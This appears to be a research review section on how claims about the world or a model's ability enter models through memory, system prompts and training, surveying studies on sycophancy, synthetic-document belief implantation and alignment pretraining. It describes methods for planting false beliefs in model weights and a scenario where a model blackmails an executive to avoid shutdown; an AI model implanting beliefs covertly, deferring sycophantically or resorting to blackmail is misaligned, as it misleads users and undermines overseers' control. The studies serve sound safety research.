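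When a claim is saved to memory, losing its hedge can matter more than losing its source. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents granted access 81% of the time when their memory contained a flat statement that Alice had administrator clearance, and just as often when the statement began with "a user states". When it began with "a user thinks", they never granted access. If self-descriptions work the same way, "a user states that this model can solve research problems" could have as much influence as the bare claim, and "a user thinks" could have almost none. The contrast may be smaller for claims about ability, though, because caution is the obvious response to doubt when granting access to a system.

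### Notes that agents write for themselves

Some agents decide what to write down and read it back in later sessions. The rewritten harness in the AES work similarly carried a researcher's message into later runs. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested this kind of memory on 16 models, each in two agent frameworks (Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw). In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a doubtful claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new one, so that only the agent's notes could preserve the claim.

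In one task, the user insisted that discarding belongings is never right and praised a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent noted that the user preferred it. In the new chat, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client. The request didn't mention Sentimental Archiving, but the agent told the client to catalogue every item using that method.

The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it hadn't. Nothing carried over in the second group, so the questions alone produced those answers. Agents chose what to save, so a model that saved a claim may have been more inclined to agree with it anyway. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points between runs of the same task, and 25.3 between runs of the same model and framework, so differences between tasks or between models can't explain most of it.

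Newer models failed less often. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol, which saved the claim in only 20.0% of runs. But across the latest generation of four model families, a saved claim still raised the failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8%.

Whether agents saved a claim depended heavily on its form. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of claims that users gave as personal opinions, 57% of those given as procedures for future tasks and 74% of those presented as notes the users had written. OpenClaw saved 7% of the opinions and 77% of the procedures. So an agent probably wouldn't save "I think you can solve research problems", but there is a good chance it would save "from now on, work on research problems for at least an hour". The saved instruction could make later attempts longer even if the model held no view of its own ability.

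In 38.8% of runs, the agent's note also gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, presenting it as a stable preference, a fact or a reusable procedure. In 25.0%, the note left out the source. Saved claims also affected answers to later questions from other fields, where the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one.

Mao and colleagues then tried to undo the effect in MiniMax-M3. With Hermes-Agent and questions in the same field, the failure rate fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note. Telling the agent to treat all its notes as unverified lowered the rate most, to 27.8%. About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two rounds of editing, so the editing must have helped partly by changing how the agent treated them.

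### Whether stored information increases agreement

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that when a model has memory, a user's belief can influence an answer without the user repeating it. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured this with real chat histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person was at all at fault.

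The models answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a short memory profile made from those conversations. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
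| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised, so the amount of information about the user can't explain the difference. Jain and colleagues suspect the cause was the instruction to personalise the reply, which accompanied the profile. Part of the increase in sycophancy may have nothing to do with the user, because unrelated conversations also raised it by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers had to build their own profiles because companies don't offer their memory features to developers. Most of the models are also now old.

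Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, placed stored memories in the system prompt, as they report that commercial assistants usually do. Half of the 18 models they tested gave in to the user's stored beliefs in at least 97.8% of cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, did so in 59%. These figures overstate the everyday risk. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any of three replies was bad. If p is the chance that a single reply fails, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

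1 − (1 − p)³,

so a rate of 97.8% corresponds to about 72% per reply, and 59% to about 26%. Switching the memories off reduced failures substantially, which does tie much of the problem to memory.

Filtering memories can reduce sycophancy, but it can also block helpful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only memories whose wording closely resembled the question, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. A filter that strict would probably also exclude a true and useful note that the model can solve research problems.

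Even accurate, relevant memories can lead a model to wrong answers. *Memadapter* (2026) reports that adding them lowered accuracy on three benchmarks from 96% to 68%, from 100% to 84% and from 92% to 80%. Every answer that went from right to wrong followed the memory. The percentages could come from as few as 25 questions per benchmark, so the exact size of each drop is unreliable.

The most relevant recent test, from October 2026, found a smaller effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages containing claims, including some about the nature of AI, and counted agreement only when the claim needed correcting or qualifying. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised such agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Long, impersonal text lowered it slightly, unlike the unrelated conversations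 in Jain and colleagues' work. A memory that the user believes in the model's abilities may therefore make the model somewhat more likely to agree with the next claim about those abilities, but this would be deference to the user, not evidence that the earlier facts had persuaded it.

### Facts that a company restates in every conversation

A company can get a claim into new conversations far more reliably than any user can. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), dated 1 September, states near the beginning that the model "is the most intelligent generally available model". The June prompt for Claude Fable 5 (2026) made the same claim about that model. On Anthropic's website and apps, Claude reads the claim at the start of every conversation, so s and r are both effectively 1. The claim lasts until Anthropic edits the text, and Anthropic notes that these prompts don't apply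 to developers who use the model through its API.

E may still be small, because the sentence ranks the model against others and contains no instruction to attempt anything. In the Wharton test, removing "You are a very intelligent assistant" made no noticeable difference to average performance, though the models tested were much older.

The same prompt gives the end of June 2026 as the limit of Claude's reliable knowledge and instructs Claude to neither confirm nor deny later claims that it can't check by searching. If a user cites a proof from October 2026 as evidence that models can reason, a Claude without web search should neither confirm nor deny the report, however strong the evidence would be if true.

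The published text is only part of the prompt. When Willison asked about a missing passage, Claude replied that further blocks follow the core prompt, including memory notes and instructions for searching past chats. This is Claude's own account, but it fits how the features work. Outsiders therefore can't check exactly how Anthropic tells Claude to use a memory, and the results of Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions matter a lot.

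### The delayed route through training

A user's chats can also become training data, a process that is separate from memory and much slower. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it doesn't train on content from its business and education workspaces. Anthropic's memory guide doesn't cover training. For Gemini, Make Tech Easier's *Google Gemini Will Soon Remember Your Old Chats* warns that turning off memory doesn't affect chats already being used for training.

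A company doesn't necessarily use every chat it has permission to use. OpenAI's memory page doesn't explain how the company selects or filters chats, which later model might learn from them, or what happens to a chat's influence on a model if the user deletes the chat after training. It also doesn't specify what the training data would be, which could be the words of the conversation or only a user's judgement that one reply was better than another.

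Training on such judgements might teach a model something other than the claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public datasets of human preferences between replies. For disputed claims about the nature of AI, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 12.1 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 11.1 in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, which drew its raters from five countries, they preferred the less agreeable reply more often, by 3.2 points. A model trained on the first two could learn to agree with whatever users say about AI, including that it can't reason.

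## Facts in the prompt compared with facts trained into the model

If a company trained a model on text stating that the model can solve research problems, the claim would be in the weights and present in every new conversation without a note or system prompt. But the model might have learned only to repeat the claim. Researchers have studied this by putting the same invented fact into a model's prompt or its weights and checking how far the model relies on it.

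### Three tests of belief depth

Belief depth is the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured it with three tests:

- Generality: does the model use the claim in related tasks that don't mention it?
- Robustness: does the model keep to the claim when someone argues against it or asks the model to examine it?
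- Internal representations: does the model's internal activity for the claim resemble its activity for true statements?

One of the false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that repeats 450°F when asked about cakes but writes 350°F into a recipe would fail the first test. Passing all three tests would rule out mere repetition, though it would not establish an inner conviction.

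The researchers implanted 24 false facts of four kinds, which differ in how strongly the model's training contradicts them.

| Kind of fact | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
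| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. In most experiments they implanted one fact at a time into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that was fairly old by October 2025.

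### Prompting, editing and training

Slocum and colleagues compared three methods, one of which was prompting. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible and kept the one that worked best, which is a much stronger attempt than a user's single sentence.

The second method edits the weights directly, using a technique called AlphaEdit that treats part of the model as a store of associations. AlphaEdit adjusts the weights so that the model's internal activity at the end of a phrase such as "the best temperature for baking cakes" leads to "450°F". Because AlphaEdit handles one short association at a time, the researchers had to break each description into single-sentence claims.

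The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model further on generated documents that treat the claim as true. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, at a cost of about $80. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each generated document. Without these two measures, the trained model tended to bring up the fact in answers to unrelated questions.

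### Prompted facts in related tasks

To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules of a commercial bakery kitchen, or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. If the model treats 450°F as correct, its code should set the oven to that temperature, and its budget might allow for ovens wearing out sooner.

Prompting and document training both passed this test for every kind of fact except the egregious ones, where the results were weaker. The prompted model used its false facts in practical tasks and in estimates that depended on them only indirectly. Direct editing mostly failed, often because it changed one association without changing what followed from it. Making more edits per claim did not consistently help.

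A user's statement can affect a model's work well beyond the next answer, as long as the statement remains in the context window. That may be enough for a user who only wants help with one hard problem.

### Prompted facts under scrutiny

The prompted facts did much worse on the robustness tests. In one, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should say what it "actually" believed. In another, they asked it to find the error in a passage that agreed with the implanted fact. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

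The prompted model and the directly edited model often gave up their facts. The model trained on documents usually kept its fact, and sometimes gave Claude supporting details from the invented world.

The log-odds sum used earlier for facts in a conversation suggests why a prompted fact can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose the weights give the false answer log-odds of −4, and a convincing prompt adds 6 (both numbers are invented). The total is +2, so the model gives the false answer 88% of the time, in both ordinary questions and related tasks. If an instruction to ignore what it was told cancels the prompt's contribution, the total returns to −4 and the model gives the false answer about 2% of the time. Training that raised the starting log-odds to +2 would also produce the false answer 88% of the time, but the model would have no text to disregard.

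This is an interpretation, and the test was less fair to the system prompt, because telling a model to disregard a recent influence targets a prompt especially directly. The debate is better evidence because Claude had to argue against the fact itself, and the prompted model often gave way there too.

Some trained facts also failed. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Egregiously false facts were generally the least robust. Prior plausibility, measured as the probability that the original model gave to a false answer, accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well document training worked across the 24 facts.

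Longer reasoning didn't undo the training. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think critically for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. It switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of its reasoning. In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice but chose 450°F. Newer models reason for far longer, so this result may not hold for them.

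### What the internal activity showed

For the third test, the researchers trained a probe on 200 general-knowledge questions to distinguish true from false statements, then applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the egregious facts. By this measure, a prompt could make a false claim look true in the model's internal activity about as well as training could.

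A stricter search found differences. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and looked for any single pattern that separated false from true. They tested each fact with a probe trained on the other 59. The probes identified most of the false facts, whichever method had implanted them. The exceptions were highly plausible facts implanted by document training: all those dated after the model's training data, and three of the five about earlier events.

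The probe may have picked up on a difference in wording rather than disbelief, because the generated documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages. The implanted true facts helped to control for such quirks but couldn't remove them all. The arguments are better evidence than the probes that the prompted facts were shallow, because the prompted facts failed more clearly in the arguments.

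### What makes a trained fact stick

Variety in the documents mattered more than their credibility. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the fact roughly as well as one trained on varied documents, but used the fact much less in related tasks. Replacing famous institutions with invented ones made no clear difference. Models usually began to adopt the false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens of training.

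The researchers put a warning at the top of every document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. When asked, the model could tell that the documents were unreliable. Training on them still implanted most of the false facts almost as well as training without the warning, and only the egregious ones were implanted noticeably less well.

In one version, however, the researchers trained the model on chats whose system prompt told it to pretend that the false fact was true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training had changed how the model played a role but not how it ordinarily answered. If so, training a model to play a brilliant mathematician might not change what it says about itself outside the role.

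Most of these results come from Llama 3.3 70B, the model the researchers used to develop their method. But document training worked at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones, and a version using synthetic chats worked very well on GPT-4.1, so the technique probably doesn't work only on small models.

### Training a model to accept facts in its prompt

Document training requires a new training run for each fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a labelled field of its system prompt. Such a model would combine the two methods, since the fact would be in the prompt and the tendency to accept it would be in the weights.

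The training data covered 10,280 false facts, with hundreds of documents for most of them. Each training example stated a fact in the labelled field, followed by a document that took the fact for granted. One example stated that a spacecraft had found Jupiter's Great Red Spot gone, then gave a document about its disappearance. The model learned to predict the document but not the field. After many such examples, it should have learned to treat whatever is in the field as part of the world.

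The researchers added some true facts so the model wouldn't learn to treat the field as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary requests with an empty, missing or irrelevant field, which taught the model to behave normally when the fact was irrelevant to the answer. They then tested the model on facts that weren't in its training data.

The belief rate counts an answer only if it follows the fact and never cites the prompt as the source, even in the model's written reasoning. The original Qwen3-8B scored very low because, although it often went along with a fact in the prompt, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from.

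Training on more facts made the model accept new ones more often. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Between the last two points, each tenfold increase in the number of facts added about

(0.86 − 0.65) / 2 ≈ 0.11.

Training on more documents about the same facts helped less than training on more facts. With 40 training facts, the belief rate rose from 0.21 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. The model seems to have learned a general habit by training on varied facts, much as Slocum and colleagues' model learned to apply a single fact by training on varied documents about it.

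The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the belief rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000, so the effect extended beyond the researchers' own material.

### How it compared with plain prompting and document training

For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one fact. The single model came close to the separate models at reasoning about a fact's consequences and making estimates that depended on the fact, except for facts dated after its training data. In practical tasks, it cited the prompt far more often than they did.

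Further training rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. The model then matched the separately trained models on some tests. But this training rewarded almost exactly what the belief rate measures, so the model may have learned to stop citing the prompt without accepting the fact more deeply. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

They therefore also looked for signs of doubt in the model's internal activity. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates the activity at a given layer into the words it would tend to produce, and counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". These were the average counts just after the model had read the labelled field.

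| Model and statement | Words of falsity among the top ten |
|---|---|
| Original model, false fact | 0.534 |
| Original model, true fact | 0.007 |
| Separately trained model, its own false fact | 0.006 |
| Separately trained model, another false fact | 0.324 |
| Single model for any fact, false fact | 0.013 |
| Single model for any fact, true fact | 0.010 |

The single model's activity showed almost no sign that the new fact was false, which supports the claim that training changed more than its choice of words. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because after the same training the lens also found fewer words about falsity for false statements outside the labelled field. The model may have become less likely to flag falsehoods in its system prompt in general.

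### Why the belief still gave way

When the model endorsed a false fact, the researchers then challenged it twice. The user first wrote that reliable sources contradicted the fact, and then that authoritative references stated the opposite. Across 80 facts, the original model endorsed the fact and kept endorsing it after both challenges in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model and 55% for the version with the additional reward. Separately trained models did so even more often.

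Training raised resistance from almost nothing to about half, but a fact in the prompt was still easier to dislodge than a fact in the weights. One likely reason is that the model still had its original knowledge. The researchers had chosen training settings so that the false fact had no effect without the labelled field. A challenge therefore only had to weaken the influence of one sentence for the model to return to the true answer. The training documents also contained no users who disagreed, so the model had no practice in defending a fact.

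Hidden doubt explains little of why models abandon some facts more readily than others. The model without the additional reward was no more likely to abandon facts that produced more words related to falsity (a correlation of 0.03). With the reward, the correlation was moderate (−0.37). A model can apparently accept a fact without visible signs of doubt and still abandon it when a user objects, as models do with correct answers in ordinary conversations.

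The task may be harder with larger models. In Qwen3.6-27B, a larger and newer model, agreement with the facts rose to about 0.9, but the rate of agreement without citing the prompt stayed at or below 0.2. In most cases where the model appeared to believe the facts, it was following a field in the prompt that it openly mentioned.

Researchers asked the models whether things were real, including invented ones such as the "Ondari River". The average probability of "real" was higher for real things than for invented ones by 0.94 in the original model, 0.84 in the single model and 0.62 in the separately trained models. Learning one false fact very thoroughly had also made the separately trained models more likely to classify other invented things as real.

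### Facts about the model's own situation

Most of these facts were about the outside world, whereas "you can solve this" is about the model. Sutradhar and Roger tested a fact about the model with a scenario in which an email assistant learns from its inbox that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The assistant could use the affair for blackmail. The added fact was that the scenario was a real deployment and the mailbox a live account.

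This fact made no clear difference to how often the trained Qwen3.6-27B resorted to blackmail. It did so in 13 of 120 runs without the fact, 8 with the fact in the labelled field, 13 with it elsewhere in the system prompt and 20 with it in the user's message. The researchers don't claim that the model believed the fact, because behaviour alone can't show whether it did or was going along with the prompt.

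Telling the model to pursue a goal had more effect than describing that goal as a fact about it. The model resorted to blackmail in 23 of 60 runs when the system prompt told it to put practical results ahead of ethical concerns, compared with 14 when the labelled field described the same goal as a fact about the assistant, and 11 when there was no goal. If statements about ability work similarly, "keep working on this until you have a proof" could change a model's behaviour more than "you are able to prove this", but one scenario about blackmail is only slight evidence for that.

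### When the claim is true

Both studies mainly used false facts, because their effects are easier to trace to the experiment. A model that says cakes bake at 450°F must have got that claim from the experiment, whereas a model that says it can solve a problem and then solves it might have done so without being told.

A model that gives up a false fact after thinking it over has corrected itself, so the prompted model's lack of robustness was in one sense a good result. Scrutiny could instead strengthen a model's belief in a true claim about its ability, because the model can try the problem and check its work. These experiments therefore don't show that a model would also give up a prompted claim like "you can solve this".

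It is also unclear which of the four kinds of fact such a claim resembles. News of a recent AI discovery is most like an event after the training data ends, which training on documents implants easily. "You can reason" may contradict an answer the model was trained to give, as a false claim about a well-known fact does. A claim that a small model can prove a famous conjecture could be as implausible to that model as the inverse cube law.

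A matching test would need tasks that the researchers already knew the model could or couldn't solve. To find them, they could have the model attempt each task many times, restarting it whenever it stopped, and then select some tasks it can solve but usually declines and some it can't solve. Some copies of the model would receive the claim "this model can solve problems of this kind" in the prompt, while others would be trained on varied documents containing it. Control copies would get equally long texts about another subject. None of the texts could contain methods or solutions, since these could directly improve the model's mathematics.

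The three tests would then need new questions. For generality, researchers could check whether the model starts a solvable problem without being prompted, or allows enough time for it when planning a project. For robustness, a user could argue both that the model has the ability and that it doesn't, to see whether the model follows the evidence or whatever it was told last. For internal representations, researchers would have to train a probe on true and false statements about many abilities, because a probe trained on statements about cakes and capitals might not work on these.

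The most informative result would be whether the claim made the model more accurate about itself or just bolder. Let G be the increase in the share of tasks that the model attempts, compared with the control. The score would be

D = G(solvable) − G(unsolvable).

Suppose, using invented figures, that attempts rose from 40% to 70% on the solvable tasks and from 40% to 65% on the others. D would be only 0.05, and most of the change would be boldness. Researchers would also have to measure ability again after training, because changing the weights can change whether a claim about the model's ability is true.

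### Training on text about AI

Companies already train their models on a lot of text about AI. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to take risks led it to describe itself as a risk-taker. The reverse could also happen, with descriptions of AI in the training text changing how a model acts.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text, another on text filtered by software to remove most discussion of AI, and two others on ordinary text plus a set of generated documents that made up about 1% of the data. AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations in one set of documents, and deceived people, sought power or otherwise behaved badly in the other.

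The researchers then gave each model situations in which it was an AI assistant and had to choose between a good and a harmful action. Some questions came from articles and had matching documents in the generated training text, while others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices before post-training.

| Training text about AI | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
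|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% matters most because the model wasn't trained on any documents written for those questions. It had learned something general about how an AI assistant behaves, so the result comes close to passing the generality test. The documents about harmful AI had a much smaller effect, which didn't extend to the textbook questions.

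Part of the effect survived post-training. When told in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. A company could therefore change a model's expectations about AI without retraining it from scratch.

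The models chose between two written options rather than taking actions, and they were far weaker than current models. Each version also came from a single training run, though the main effect is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The results are better evidence of what a model predicts an assistant would choose than of what the model would do over hours of work.

The results don't show that training on extra documents about well-behaved AI improves ability. After post-training, the three models trained on these documents averaged 45 to 47% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. On school mathematics they scored 30%, 37% and 36%, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. With only one run each, it isn't clear whether the documents caused the fall or the small rises in the mathematics scores.

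### Training a model to speak of itself differently

In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) trained five small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models to express feelings, intentions and self-awareness. They wrote 100 questions such as "Do you fear death?" and used 90 for training. Each model answered the questions, its original version scored how human-like the answers were, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

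The models then gave similar answers to the ten remaining questions. Qwen3-4B, for example, said it felt anxious about the end of its existence. However, the models still identified themselves as AI when asked whether they were human.

Extra training of any kind tended to lower the models' scores on other tasks. To separate this from the effect of the content, the researchers also trained copies by rewarding cold, machine-like answers. They trained every model five times each way. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the human-like and machine-like copies on BigBench Hard, a broad set of reasoning tasks, and on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

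| Model | Reasoning | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +0.34 | −1.89 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.72 | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.24 | −0.56 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.20 | −1.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.31 | −0.87 |

The reasoning scores changed only slightly, and in both directions. The three small rises are relative to copies that had also received extra training, so they aren't gains over the original models. The researchers switched off the Qwen models' written reasoning, so they didn't test whether the new self-description affected how long those models worked on a problem.

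Other changes did go beyond the trained statements. The human-like copies of all five models scored lower on TruthfulQA. They were also slightly more likely to commit to an answer and to give the right one in a test where users sometimes suggested a wrong answer. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the human-like Gemma and Llama copies changed their answers more often than the machine-like ones, while the Qwen copies showed no clear difference. Most of these effects were only a point or two. Berg and colleagues, however, found that claims of consciousness accompanied higher TruthfulQA scores, so such claims evidently have no fixed connection with truthfulness.

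None of these studies shows a gain in reasoning, but none was designed to find one. They trained models on claims about false facts, good conduct or feelings, and never on the claim that a model could solve problems it was declining. Goedecke expects reports of AI discoveries to raise models' assessment of their own abilities once the reports enter the training data, and this is still plausible. Such reports are numerous and varied, like the documents that implanted facts most deeply, and the models in Tice and colleagues' study applied stories about other AI systems to themselves. But a model that learned from such reports to expect success could also become overconfident. Only its results on problems it had previously abandoned would show whether its confidence was justified.

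<!-- Note to the editor: this section leaves out Chua et al. (2026), page S5. The researcher's note says the tool refused the paper's address as "not to be used" and leaves it to you whether the authors' forum post may be used; no decision was recorded. If you allow it, it belongs under "Training a model to speak of itself differently". -->
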